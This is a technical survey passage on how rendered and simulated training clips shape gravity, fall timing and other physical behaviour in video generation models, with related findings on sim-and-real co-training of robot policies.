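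The adapter also improved results on the two-ball test, although the training clips never show two balls. With the adapter, the upper ball in Wan 5B's videos is only about one frame early on average. The time differences in individual videos ranged from −35 to +30 frames before training and from −8 to +4 afterwards. Faster playback would explain part of this, because it shortens every time difference. Wan 5B's falls lasted 2.43 times as long as they should before training and 1.28 times as long afterwards, which alone would reduce the average difference from 4.2 frames to about 2.2. The actual difference is smaller, so the two balls also seem to fall at more similar rates.

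The evidence for inclined planes is weaker. The team generated 12 videos of cubes sliding down frictionless ramps at angles θ between 30 and 75 degrees. The acceleration should be g·sin θ, which is half of g at 30 degrees and 97% of g at 75 degrees. The team shows example videos in which the adapted model's cubes move more realistically, but it reports no measured accelerations.

The team tested the adapter on PisaBench, a collection of 361 real videos of falling objects. The average error in the object's position decreased by 14%, from 0.148 to 0.127. The overlap between the generated and the real object rose from 0.073 to 0.086, where 1 is a perfect match. The rendered clips therefore had a modest effect on real scenes. These scores do not measure effective gravity, so they do not show how much faster the objects fell.

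### The missing bounce

The sports balls in the training clips land without bouncing, which is an obvious artifact. The team left bounces out deliberately because it wanted to measure only the fall, and because a realistic bounce depends on the materials of the ball and the ground.

The missing bounce affects much of the training data. Each clip lasts two seconds, and a fall from four metres, the greatest height in the clips, takes 0.90 seconds. If the ball starts to fall in the first frame, more than half of every clip shows what happens after it lands. The training loss weights those frames the same as the fall. The adapter therefore learned from 100 consistent examples of basketballs, tennis balls and other sports balls that do not bounce.

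This would be a natural test of inherited error. Researchers could generate videos from a photograph of a basketball in the air, with and without the adapter, and compare how high the ball bounces. If the adapted model's balls stayed on the ground much more often, the omission would probably have passed into the model along with the faster fall. Neither the paper nor the text of Thozhiyoor and colleagues' project page reports what the adapted model's balls do after landing. The effective gravity and two-ball measurements would not reveal a lost bounce, since both stop when a ball reaches the ground.

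### Training on several gravities

In *PhysEditWorld* (June 2026), Hu, Ma and colleagues went further and trained a model on clips with many different gravities. They had game developers in mind, who often change gravity to make jumps higher or falls more dramatic. The team recorded a player's inputs in an Unreal Engine level, then replayed them under other gravity settings. The scene, starting position, character controls and camera rules stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the motion should come from gravity.

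The dataset covers 12 scenes and more than 100 hours of play. The team trained on 1,530 combinations of scene, action and gravity from nine scenes and tested on 170 from the other three. The training combinations used gravity at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 20 times Earth's. The team fine-tuned a 5-billion-parameter Wan model with LoRA and stated the gravity in each caption, for example as "gravity: 0.25g".

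To measure the result, software reconstructs the camera's path from a generated video of a fall. The team then fits a straight line to the camera's downward speed over time, and the slope of the line stands for the acceleration. The units are arbitrary, because the software cannot recover the true size of the scene. The paper reports one test group of three settings:

| Requested gravity | Slope before fine-tuning | Slope after fine-tuning |
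|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × Earth | 0.0002 | 0.1766 |
| 0.75 × Earth | 0.0046 | 0.3983 |
| 10 × Earth | 0.0009 | 0.6214 |

Before fine-tuning, the camera barely accelerates at any gravity setting. Afterwards it does accelerate, and more so when the caption specifies stronger gravity. None of the three values is among the training settings, which suggests that the model can interpolate between the values it was trained on.

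The test compares only three gravity settings, however, so results in random order would match the requested order one time in six. The response may also be weak. The requested gravity increases 40-fold from the lowest setting to the highest, but the slope increases only 3.5-fold, although errors in the reconstructed scale could distort that ratio. The paper also reports that the untouched model puts 33.3% of pairs of settings in the right order, but the slopes printed for that model have two of the three pairs in order, or 66.7%. The improvement in ordering may therefore be only from two correct pairs to three.

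Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned LingBot-World, an interactive world model, and tested it on a character walking towards the edge of a roof. The original model kept the character near the edge even while the player held down the forward key. After fine-tuning, the character walked off the roof and fell faster when the requested gravity was stronger. This is a single case study, but it shows that rendered clips can change how a world model responds to an action.

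In another experiment, the team trained a vision-language model to estimate gravity from the clips. Its accuracy at sorting held-out clips into low, normal and high gravity rose from 25% to 95%. The frames therefore contain enough information to identify the gravity without a caption. Some of that information may come from the character's animation rather than from falling, because the pipeline also slows the animation in low gravity.

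### Would wrong clips teach wrong gravity?

In these experiments, a small number of rendered clips changed the gravity in a model's videos. The training included no check against real-world gravity, so if a simulator error gives the clips the wrong gravity, they should move the model towards that wrong value.

There is good evidence that a few clips can change a video model's gravity. Thozhiyoor and colleagues more than tripled Wan 5B's effective gravity with 100 clips, and *PhysResponse* (2026) also reports lower gravity errors after fine-tuning, including on real videos. But Wan 5B reached only 65% of the gravity in its training clips, so an engine error of a few percent would be hard to detect.

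The claim that nothing in training favours the true value holds for the ordinary loss, which compares the model's prediction only with the clip. Even a reward designed to teach physics may not favour it. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, reward a model for generating motion with constant acceleration. They estimate the apparent movement φ between neighbouring frames and penalize the size of

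φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)

This expression is zero whenever the acceleration is constant, so a ball accelerating downwards at 2 or 20 m/s² scores as well as one accelerating at 9.81. Another term compares the generated frames with simulated ones, so if it affects the model's gravity at all, it pulls it towards the simulator's setting.

But the claim is too strong for a model's training as a whole, because most models also learn from real footage, which contains information about real gravity. Some of that information is misleading. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Pulse of Motion* that internet video mixes normal footage with slow motion and time-lapse, and that models are usually trained without information about which is which. For instance, footage recorded at 60 frames per second and played at 24 shows an effective gravity of 9.81 × (24/60)², or 1.57 m/s², which is close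 to what the untouched models produce.

Gao and colleagues blame this mixture for the unstable speeds in generated videos, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues list it as one possible reason for the slow falls. If they are right, video models have already learned wrong gravity from unlabelled real recordings. Measuring finished models cannot establish the cause, however, so researchers would need to train one model with the slow footage and one without it, then compare them.

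Training should move a model towards the gravity in the clips, so whether the model gets worse depends on the gravity it starts with. Clips with half of Earth's gravity would probably improve Wan 5B, because 4.9 m/s² is much closer to the true value than the model's 1.81 m/s². An improvement after training on simulated clips therefore doesn't prove that the simulator's physics is correct.

### Objections and the missing experiment

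The captions in *PhysEditWorld* state the gravity, whereas simulator errors come without labels. This limits what the experiment can show about such errors, because a model could learn that "0.25g" calls for a slow fall without changing its behaviour under ordinary captions. Thozhiyoor and colleagues did change the model's behaviour under a caption that gives no value for gravity, but they used clips with the correct gravity. Neither study trained a model on wrong gravity without labels.

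Video models may also lack a stable gravity before they are trained on the clips. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) asked three open video models for different values of gravity, bounciness and other properties. When two of the models produced motion that the software could measure, the values were wrong and depended on the random seed, not the request. A model's average gravity can therefore hide several different values, and a fair test has to use the same seeds before and after training.

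Another objection is that correct clips may only bring out knowledge the model already has. Thozhiyoor and colleagues favour this explanation because 100 examples seem too few to teach gravity from scratch. If they are right, clips with incorrect gravity might have a weaker effect, since the model would have no existing knowledge for them to bring out.

Some studies do find information about physics inside video models. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, fed simulated videos of thrown balls to three models and tried to calculate each video's gravity from the models' internal activations. A linear formula using the activations for a single time step explained 41 to 81% of the variation in gravity, compared with 7 to 12% using the compressed video at the same step. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, used a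 similar method to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones. Their accuracy was 81% with a small Wan model and no better than chance with the compressed video alone.

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) shows that such comparisons can exaggerate how much information is hidden in a model's activations. Measuring how much the compressed video changes from frame to frame also reveals whether a scene is possible, with 78% accuracy on pairs of videos. Ghorbani also studied models that generate human movement. Most of the information that seemed to be only in their activations was also found in their unfinished output when he examined both equally carefully. The clearest exception was how fast a jumping body falls, which could be predicted somewhat better from one model's activations early in the generation process.

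These results only weakly support the objection. Kneifl and colleagues measured the gravity in videos that the models received as input. A model that can represent the gravity of any video will not necessarily use 9.81 m/s² when it generates a video. The same ability might help it learn a wrong value.

A model might also apply a wrong gravity only to scenes that look rendered. But the improvement on PisaBench suggests that some of what a model learns from correct rendered clips carries over to other scenes.

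Searches of recent preprints found no study that trains a video model on wrong physics without labels and then tests it on real scenes, though one may exist. In an inexpensive experiment, researchers could render Thozhiyoor and colleagues' 100 clips at gravities of 4.9, 9.81 and 19.6 m/s², and train a separate adapter on each set with identical captions. All three adapted models could then generate videos from the same photographs and seeds. If the clips determine what the model learns, the effective gravity in these videos should increase with the gravity used in training. If correct clips mainly bring out knowledge the model already has, the adapter trained at 19.6 m/s² should not make objects fall much faster than the one trained at 9.81.

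## What a model learned from simulated falling objects

A sampling error can mislead a video model even if every simulated fall is correct, for example when all the falls start within a narrow range of heights and distances. Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence of this in *PISA Experiments*. They fine-tuned Open-Sora, an openly available video model, on 5,000 simulated clips of falling objects, then tested it on 361 real drops and 60 simulated ones. The real drops come from the PisaBench benchmark, which Thozhiyoor and colleagues also used to test their gravity adapter.

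### Training on 5,000 simulated drops

The clips come from Kubric, a program that runs the PyBullet physics engine and renders the result in Blender. Each clip lasts two seconds, or 32 frames. One to six household objects fall from a height of 0.5 to 1.5 metres onto the floor or a pile of up to four other objects. The falling objects are 1 to 3 metres from a level, motionless camera 0.4 to 0.6 metres above the ground. The team says these ranges match those in its real videos.

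About 15 volunteers filmed the real drops. They hung an object from a thin wire, released it and recorded the fall with a phone on a tripod at 120 frames per second. Each clip begins at the release, so the object is at rest in the first frame. The video model receives that frame and, if it accepts text, a short caption.

The main score is the average distance between the object's centre in the generated video and its centre in the original, apparently measured as a fraction of the picture's size. The simulated drops come in two sets of 30, one with objects and backgrounds from the training clips and one with new ones.

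| Model | Real drops | Simulated, familiar objects | Simulated, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 0.174 | 0.149 | 0.140 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 0.138 | 0.112 | 0.101 |
| Open-Sora | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| Open-Sora, fine-tuned | 0.076 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| The same, with a motion reward | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

In many videos from the models without fine-tuning, the object hangs in the air, and in some it rises. After fine-tuning, objects fall consistently, collide and roll, although some turn blurry or vanish after a collision. The last row shows results after a second stage of training, which rewards the model when the movement in its video resembles that in the simulated clip. This stage brings the model's motion closer to the simulator's and also reduces its error on real drops, so the simulator's motion must have been more realistic than the model's own.

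The fine-tuned model's falls depend on ordinary footage from pretraining as well as on the simulator. When the team reset Open-Sora's video-generating network to random weights, keeping only the pretrained part that compresses the frames, and trained it on 5,000 simulated clips, it did much worse than the fine-tuned model. In the main run, the network went through each clip about 128 times, and larger sets of up to 20,000 clips brought no further gain. The experiment does not separate the influence of the footage from that of the simulator.

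### What the gap on real video includes

Fine-tuning removed 74% of the error on simulated drops of familiar objects, 78% on simulated drops of new objects, and 57% on real drops. The model does no worse with new objects, so it has not just memorized the ones in its training clips. Li, Michel and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement on real video to the sim-to-real gap.

Some of the difference existed before fine-tuning. All eight models tested without fine-tuning have larger errors on the real drops than on either simulated set. These models often barely move the object, so their error largely reflects how far the object should have travelled across the picture, and that distance may be greater in the real videos. If fine-tuning had also removed 74% of the error on real drops, an error of 0.045 would have remained. The measured error was 0.076, so by this rough calculation the greater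 difficulty of the real drops leaves about 0.03 unexplained.

The rest could have several causes. The kitchens and parks in the recordings do not look like Kubric's renders. Real bottles bounce and topple in ways that PyBullet only approximates, and some real drops may lie outside the ranges in the training clips. Matching a recording at 120 frames per second to a generated video with a lower frame rate can also introduce small timing errors. The simulated fall itself is an unlikely cause. PyBullet takes 240 steps per second here, so even with the semi-implicit Euler rule, an object that should fall one metre would fall less than 1% too far.

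The published scores average over the whole clip. Separate scores for the frames before and after the first contact would help narrow down the source of the errors. Until the object touches something, its path depends only on gravity and perspective, so an error in those earlier frames cannot come from simulated bounces or friction.

### Why one picture leaves the fall time open

For a level camera, perspective and gravity together give the height of the falling object in the picture:

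y(t) = (f/Z)·(Y₀ − ½·g·t²)

Here f is the camera's focal length, Z is the object's depth (its distance from the camera), and Y₀ is its starting height relative to the camera. The factor f/Z makes distant objects and their motion look smaller. The object's acceleration in the picture is f·g/Z, so doubling the depth halves that acceleration, just as halving gravity would.

A single image does not determine the depth of a ball, because a small ball nearby and a large ball further away can cover exactly the same pixels. If the camera is half a metre above the floor and the line of sight to the ball rises 1 metre for every 4 metres of distance, a ball Z metres away is 0.5 + 0.25·Z metres above the floor. A ball 2 metres away is therefore 1 metre up and takes 0.45 seconds to land, while a ball 18 metres away is 5 metres up and takes 1.01 seconds. Shadows and familiar objects narrow the possibilities,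 but they rarely determine the depth exactly.

A model has to infer the missing depth from its training clips. If balls that look like this one are equally common at all depths between 1 and 3 metres, their average fall time is 0.45 seconds. If the depths run from 2 to 18 metres, the average is 0.77 seconds. The physics can be perfect in both sets of clips, but if the ball is 2 metres away and the model lets it fall for 0.77 seconds, the effective gravity is only about 3.4 m/s². A tester could easily blame the engine's gravity setting for an error that comes from the choice of distances in the clips.

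A dataset's chosen ranges therefore act as assumptions about the world, even if every simulated fall is exact. In PISA the assumptions suit the test, because the real drops have similar heights and distances. They would suit a cup falling from a balcony much less well. The clips also contain assumptions that nobody had to write down as a range, such as that every object that starts in mid-air falls. A model trained on such clips might also generate video of a hanging ceiling lamp falling, and PisaBench would not reveal this error, because all of its videos show drops.

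### Drops from outside the training range

The team tested the fine-tuned model on new simulated drops from heights of up to 2.5 metres and at depths of up to 5 metres. The average error in landing time was 0.091 seconds inside the training range and 0.187 seconds, or about three frames, outside it. The overlap between the generated and true objects fell from 0.155 inside the range to 0.049 outside it. The position error rose only from 0.036 to 0.044, perhaps because distant objects move less in the picture.

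Falls from greater heights take longer, so we should expect some increase in the timing error. The size of the increase would also fit a model whose falls last no longer than those in its training clips. A fall from 1.5 metres, the greatest height in the clips, takes 0.55 seconds, and a fall from 2.5 metres takes 0.71 seconds. A model that gave both falls the same duration would make the higher one 0.16 seconds too short. But the error was published without a sign, so it does not show whether the objects land too early or too late.

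Li, Michel and colleagues suggest that the model may struggle to learn a general law that combines gravity with perspective. Or it may have learned the clips' assumptions quite well. Even a perfect learner, shown an object 5 metres away with no clues to its depth, would place it between 1 and 3 metres away and mispredict its fall. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by supplying three opening frames instead of one, since the first movements reveal the object's acceleration in the picture.

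More clips of the same kind do not seem to solve the problem. Le and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 50,000 Kubric clips of falling, thrown and sliding objects. On a test with higher, faster and steeper motions than those in training, the position error rose from 0.110 to 0.130 and the acceleration error from 3.3 to 6.1. Their constant-acceleration reward reduced the acceleration error on this test to 5.2, still above the rewarded model's error of 3.0 within the training range.

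### Fifty pictures, each with many possible landings

When one picture allows many fall times, a world model should produce each of them as often as it occurs. To test this, the PISA team made a separate training set of 5,000 clips. It drew depths evenly between 2 and 18 metres and resized the objects so that they looked the same in the opening frame at every depth. It also switched off shadows, which could have revealed the depth. The correct probability density of the fall time t is then

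p(t) = g·t / (β·(Z_max − Z_min))

between the shortest and longest possible falls, where β is the slope of the line of sight (0.25 in the example above). Long falls are more likely than short ones. This is because equal steps in depth add equal amounts of height, and each extra metre of height adds less time than the one before.

The team trained a model on these clips and generated 128 videos from each of 50 pictures. It then compared the fall times in the videos with the correct distribution using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. The fall times did not match the correct distribution for any of the 50 pictures.

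This fault differs from an inherited sampling error, because a model that reproduced the distribution of depths in its training clips would have passed. Each video the model generated matched a real fall at some possible depth. Only the frequencies of those depths were wrong, which could also happen with a model trained on real footage.

The test detects a mismatch but doesn't measure its size. In the example above, the possible fall times span only about nine frames, so software that recorded every landing one frame late would probably cause a failure. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings* (2026) uses a more informative measure on the same kind of drops. It divides the average difference between landings in generated videos by the average difference in simulated ones. A ratio below 1 means the generated outcomes are too alike. The paper also proposes a training objective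 meant to correct how often a model produces each outcome.

### Imitating the nearest training case

Before PISA, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, that video models perform poorly outside their training range. They trained models from scratch on two-dimensional simulations of moving balls, so no depth information was missing. The models received three opening frames, which showed each ball's speed. After training on 3 million clips of balls moving at constant speed, the largest of the main models had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the measuring software's error of 0.010 on perfect videos. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the model's error was 0.427. More clips and larger models did not consistently reduce this error.

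Further experiments suggested why. In one, the training clips contained only slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up to resemble the balls in the training clips. When the gap between the two speed ranges was narrower, most predictions were correct. In another experiment, the team trained the model on clips of fast balls and their mirror images. When the model was then shown a slow ball moving right, its predicted video sometimes had the ball turn around and move left.

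Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalization, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. What counts as close is not obvious. A slow ball moving right is nearer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to a fast ball moving left, so the reversed balls must have resembled the mirrored clips in some way other than velocity.

The team also tested which features determine the match. It trained a model on balls of one colour and squares of another, then tested it on the opposite pairings. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases. Colour had the strongest influence, followed by size, speed and shape. When colour and speed always went together in the training clips, the model kept the colour of a test ball and changed its speed. An accidental link between appearance and motion can therefore produce wrong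 motion even when the simulator computed every clip correctly.

The model handled new combinations of familiar objects better when it had trained on more combinations. Each scene used four of eight object types, which gives 70 possible combinations. Human raters judged 67% of the model's videos of unfamiliar combinations physically abnormal when it had trained on 6 combinations, 18% with 30, and 10% with 60. The number of training clips also grew tenfold, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

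### Later tests of imitation

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, used the same simulator and confirmed the failure. When they trained a standard video diffusion model on five kinds of motion, its average position error rose from 0.086 within the training range to 0.592 outside it. Their own model's error rose only from 0.050 to 0.068. That model reduces each frame to a set of coordinates x, measures their speed v and acceleration a from the opening frames, and then repeats three steps:

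a_new = a + F(v, x)

v_new = v + a_new

x_new = x + v_new

The network learns only F, the change in acceleration. An unfamiliar speed causes little trouble because the model measures it and carries it forward instead of generating it from its training. But the researchers built this rule into the model and tested it only on simple simulated objects.

Pretraining seems to reduce imitation without any such rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 rendered clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The pendulum's effective length, which can be calculated from the timing of its swing, ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in the training clips. The team tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. In all 36 cases, the swing in the fine-tuned Wan model's video matched a length outside the training range,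 below it for the shorter pendulum and above it for the longer one. Two models trained from scratch followed ordinary lamp clips more closely than Wan did but passed this test in only 14 to 18 of the 36 cases.

Wan also generated a swing with the right timing from a photograph of a real lamp, although the timing was checked against the equation of motion, not against footage of that lamp. The length of a pendulum is visible in the picture, unlike the depth of a falling object in PISA. That may be one reason Wan did better on unfamiliar lengths than Open-Sora did on unfamiliar drops.

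The pretrained models still picked up accidental features of the clips. In every training clip, the lamp's support was in the centre of the frame. When the team moved it 75 centimetres to the side, four of the six models shifted it back towards the centre, by a median of 7.5 to 29 centimetres depending on the model. The lamp also started every training clip at rest in its normal hanging position. When the opening picture showed a lamp raised by 60 degrees, two of the models, Hunyuan and Helios, left it frozen there in all 40 trials. After two seconds of video of a swinging lamp, both continued the swing. From a single picture of a lamp raised by only 10 or 20 degrees, each of the six models produced a swing in at least 78 of 80 trials. Hunyuan and Helios had therefore learned how the lamp moves, but could not start the motion from a single picture of a lamp so far from its starting position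 in the training clips.

Wan reproduced a simulation setting that no caption or other input stated. The damping ratio, which determines how quickly a swing dies away, was 0.005 for the team's simulated lamps and an estimated 0.0053 for the lamps in Wan's videos. But the match depends on how the video is generated. Wan builds long videos in overlapping two-second pieces, and when the team kept fewer new frames from each piece, the estimated damping rose to as much as twice its usual value.

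## Mixing rendered and real video without learning the rendered look

In the lamp experiment, fine-tuning on rendered clips alone carried a damping setting from the simulator into Wan's videos. Developers often mix rendered clips with recordings instead, hoping the model will learn the motion without the artificial look. *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, rendered 32,847 clips of still objects seen by a moving camera and 18,364 clips of people moving in simple rooms. They added these clips to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on more than 200 million real videos.

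The team chose three tasks that video models often fail: energetic human movement, a camera circling an object (a "spin shot"), and a subject against a plain background. It wrote ten prompts for each row of the table below and generated two videos per prompt. Human raters counted the successes.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | 9% | 61% |
| Dancing | 30% | 86% |
| Spin shot | 20% | 80% |
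| Plain background | 26% | 84% |

The model could apply what it learned to new subjects. The spin-shot prompts described food, animals and landscapes, none of which appear in the rendered clips.

### Cameras, assets and cheap rendering

The benefit depended on how the team filmed its virtual scenes. When the rendered clips used random camera positions, human bodies collapsed in 87% of the model's videos, for example by losing or gaining limbs. The rate was 42% with only forward shots and 23% with a mix of forward shots and shots that follow the person. The rendered characters presumably kept all their limbs from every angle, so the collapses seem to come from a sampling error in the choice of viewpoints.

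The random cameras may not have harmed the model. It already failed on 91% of the gymnastics videos and 70% of the dancing videos before it saw any rendered clips, although not every failure was a collapsed body. Clips from odd angles may have taught it little about the ordinary views the prompts asked for.

Poor 3D models and low-quality rendering also greatly reduce success rates. Low-quality objects cut the rate for spin shots from 85% to 22.5%, about the model's starting rate. Low-quality rendering cut it from 83.3% to 41.7% for gymnastics and from 95% to 17.5% for plain backgrounds. These scores do not separate motion from appearance, because the raters' instructions count a video as a failure if its subject looks animated, even when the camera moves correctly. Zhao and colleagues show examples of objects that look like cartoons and objects that fail to turn. At least part of the drop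 therefore comes from inherited appearance errors.

### Labelling the clips as rendered

The team also changed the captions so that they named movements precisely. It described each character, movement, scene and camera path separately, then joined the descriptions. For the uprock, a breakdance step, success rose from 2% with generic captions to 98% with detailed ones.

The captions of rendered clips also contained tags such as "animated" or "rendered", which a user who wants a realistic video leaves out of the prompt. When the captions lacked these tags, the model succeeded on 12.5% of dance prompts, and its videos often showed animated-looking characters or collapsed bodies. Adding the tags to the captions raised the success rate to 90%, and also putting them in the negative prompt raised it to 92.5%.

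The tags mostly confined the rendered look to prompts that contain the word "rendered", but the dance moves also appeared in realistic videos. The developers wanted this, but a mistake in the movement might carry over too.

The amount of rendered video also matters. The next table gives the share of videos that followed the prompt and showed no visible trace of the renders.

| Rendered share of training clips | 3,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
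|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 85% | 80% |

The total amount of rendered video seems to matter more than its share. Training for 15,000 steps with 10% rendered video and for 3,000 steps with 50% both amount to 1,500 steps' worth of rendered clips, and the success rates are similar (60% and 55%). Further training eventually stops helping, and the failures begin to show features of the renders, such as their colour tone.

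### Subtracting the look with SimDrop

Zhao and colleagues developed SimDrop to remove what remains of the rendered look. It builds on classifier-free guidance, a common technique in image and video generation. At each denoising step, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and a second without it or with a negative prompt. The software then pushes the result away from the second prediction, which "specifies a result to avoid" (*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, 2024). *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) used the same principle to steer a model away from the flaws in data it had generated.

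SimDrop works in three steps:

1. The developers train a reference model on rendered clips, with captions that leave out whatever they want to keep. For dance clips, the captions describe the person and the room but not the movement. The reference model should then associate its captions with the rendered look, such as flicker and cartoonish faces.
2. They train the main model on the mixture of rendered and real clips.
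3. During generation, they run both models at every denoising step and subtract part of the reference model's contribution.

With V_mix for the main model and V_ref for the reference model, the formula is

l_k = V_mix(l_{k−1}, t) − α·[V_ref(l_{k−1}, t̂) − V_ref(l_{k−1}, n̂)] + β·[V_mix(l_{k−1}, t) − V_mix(l_{k−1}, n)]

Here l_{k−1} is the compressed, partly denoised video before step k, and l_k is the video after it. The user's prompt is t, the negative prompt is n, and the corresponding prompts for the reference model are t̂ and n̂. The last bracket is ordinary guidance, and the team fixes its strength β at 7.5. The middle bracket estimates the rendered look, and α sets how much of it to subtract.

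Suppose one of the numbers in l represents a yellowish tint typical of the renders, and the reference model's prompt raises it by 1 compared with its negative prompt. With α = 0.2, SimDrop lowers the tint by 0.2 in that step, while setting α to 0 leaves only ordinary guidance.

Raters compared videos made with and without SimDrop. At α = 0.1 they preferred the SimDrop version in 26% of cases and the other in 3%, and saw no difference in the rest. At α = 0.2 the figures were 39% and 8%. The exact percentages fit a test of only 38 pairs, which would mean 15 wins and 3 losses at the higher setting. SimDrop therefore seems to improve the look of a minority of videos, and the stronger setting also makes more of them look worse.

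### How often a mixture follows the simulator

Tags and visual differences affect dynamics errors through π(c), the probability that a clip with context c (the opening frames and the caption) came from the simulator. Under the mixture formula introduced earlier, a model that fits its training mixture perfectly follows the simulator with probability π(c) and reality the rest of the time.

For example, a ball might rebound to 50 centimetres in reality but 60 in the simulator, and 20% of the training data might be rendered. If the context doesn't indicate whether a video is real or rendered, π(c) is 0.2 and one in five generated videos shows the simulator's bounce. The average rebound is then 52 centimetres, so a tester who looked only at the average would conclude that every bounce was slightly too high, when a fifth of them were 10 centimetres too high and the rest were correct. If the context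 identifies the source perfectly, π(c) is 0 for every real scene, and no video generated from a real scene shows the simulator's bounce.

Most clues are imperfect. By Bayes' rule,

π(c) = s·p_sim(c) / (s·p_sim(c) + (1 − s)·p_real(c))

where s is the rendered share of the training data, and p_sim(c) and p_real(c) measure how common such a context is in each source. Suppose that unnaturally sharp shadows appear in 90% of renders and 10% of recordings. With s = 0.2, a real scene without such shadows has a π(c) of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 3%. A real scene that happens to have them has a π(c) of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Averaged over all real scenes, about 9% of the videos follow the simulator.

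Whether a model learns the rendered look depends on the share of rendered video among similar scenes, which can be close to 100% for crashes and other events that developers rarely film.

The same reasoning applies to each denoising step, where the best prediction of the clean clip x₀ is an average over the clips that fit the noisy clip x and the context. Splitting that average by source gives

E[x₀ | x, c] = w·E_sim[x₀ | x, c] + (1 − w)·E_real[x₀ | x, c]

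w = π(c)·p_sim(x | c) / (π(c)·p_sim(x | c) + (1 − π(c))·p_real(x | c))

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for robot policies. Early in generation, x is almost pure noise and contains no information about the source, so w equals π(c) and the model blends the two kinds of motion. As the noise clears, the clip begins to resemble one source more than the other, and w moves towards 0 or 1. The finished video therefore shows a rebound of either 60 or 50 centimetres rather than a height in between.

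### The cost of realistic rendering

More realistic rendering makes the model's videos look better, but it also removes the clues that keep the simulator's wrong dynamics out of real scenes. By these formulas, if the developers in the example corrected the shadows and no other clue remained, the share of real scenes with the wrong bounce would rise from 9% to 20%. This is an inference from the behaviour of an ideal model, not a measured result for video.

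A caption tag could ease the tension, since it identifies a clip as rendered however realistic it looks. If every rendered clip carries the tag and the user's prompt doesn't, π(c) is zero. But an ideal model would then learn nothing from the renders about untagged scenes, so it would avoid the errors but also miss the useful motion. Zhao and colleagues' model did learn dance moves from tagged clips, so it must have separated the sources less completely than an ideal model would.

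Real models depart from the ideal in part because they learn every source with the same limited set of weights, so what they learn from one source leaks into another. Guidance also changes how often each outcome appears, because it exaggerates whatever the prompt makes more likely. Even without guidance or mixed data, a model can get the frequencies wrong, as the fine-tuned PISA model did with its fall times.

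Limited data can also give bad examples more influence than their share of the training weight suggests. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to sort blocks with 50 correct demonstrations and 200 that used the wrong bins. The correct demonstrations had 90% of the training weight, but only 26% of the blocks the robot placed went into the right bin. An ideal model with no information about which set a demonstration came from would have placed about 90% correctly. One likely reason is that the 200 wrong demonstrations cover more arrangements of blocks, so a new arrangement usually looks most like one of them.

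### Robot policies that recognize the simulator

The closest available test of this tension is a robotics study, *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). It trained robots to push a T-shaped block into position using camera images. The robots' policies generate actions by denoising, much as a video model generates frames. With 50 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 trials. Adding simulated demonstrations raised this to as many as 19.

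The team then tested whether the policies distinguished the two sources by training small classifiers, called probes, to identify the source from a policy's internal activations. In four policies, the probes were right 100% of the time at the layer that encodes the observations and 74 to 93% of the time at the last layer. The last layer needs this information only if it helps to choose actions, so the policies probably used it.

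To control the differences between the sources, the team replaced the real world with a second simulator, which accounts for the block's momentum where the original ignores it. When the team made the two simulators look identical, the success rate fell slightly. It recovered when the policy received an extra input indicating which simulator the data came from. When both simulators had the same physics, removing the visual difference improved performance instead.

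The mixture formula predicts this pattern. A visible difference between the two sources helps when they call for different behaviour and otherwise gets in the way. This also explains why better rendering could help Zhao and colleagues so much, since their tests measure whether bodies stay intact and objects stay steady, which the renders get right.

The separation can be strong even when one simulator supplies very little of the data. Demonstrations from the second simulator made up only 2.4% of one policy's training mixture, yet in that simulator the policy moved the block much as those demonstrations did. However, a human operator recorded those demonstrations and planning software produced the rest, so the policy may have separated two styles of pushing as well as two kinds of physics.

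The study is also limited to a single task, and success dropped only slightly when the visual difference disappeared. Removing the physics difference had a larger effect, raising success by 15.5%. The study tested a policy, which outputs actions rather than video, so it does not show that a video model would keep two kinds of bounce separate.

Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other tasks: fitting a nut, hanging a mug and tidying a mug away. They combined 50 demonstrations from the target environment with about 3,000 from a simulator. In most settings, policies did better when their internal representations of the two sources were more alike. That relationship could reverse when the sources differed only in physics. In two of the tasks, policies did worse when only the physics differed than when both physics and appearance did.

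Lei and colleagues report that a policy trained on both simulated and real data does best when its representations of the two sources are close but still distinguishable. If the representations are completely different, the policy learns nothing useful from the simulator, and if they are identical, it mixes up the two sources' actions. On real robots, a method that encouraged similar representations while also labelling the source averaged 21 successes in 30 trials, taking the best mixing ratio for each task. Plain mixing and labels alone each averaged 15.3, and the two methods that only encouraged similarity averaged 14.3.

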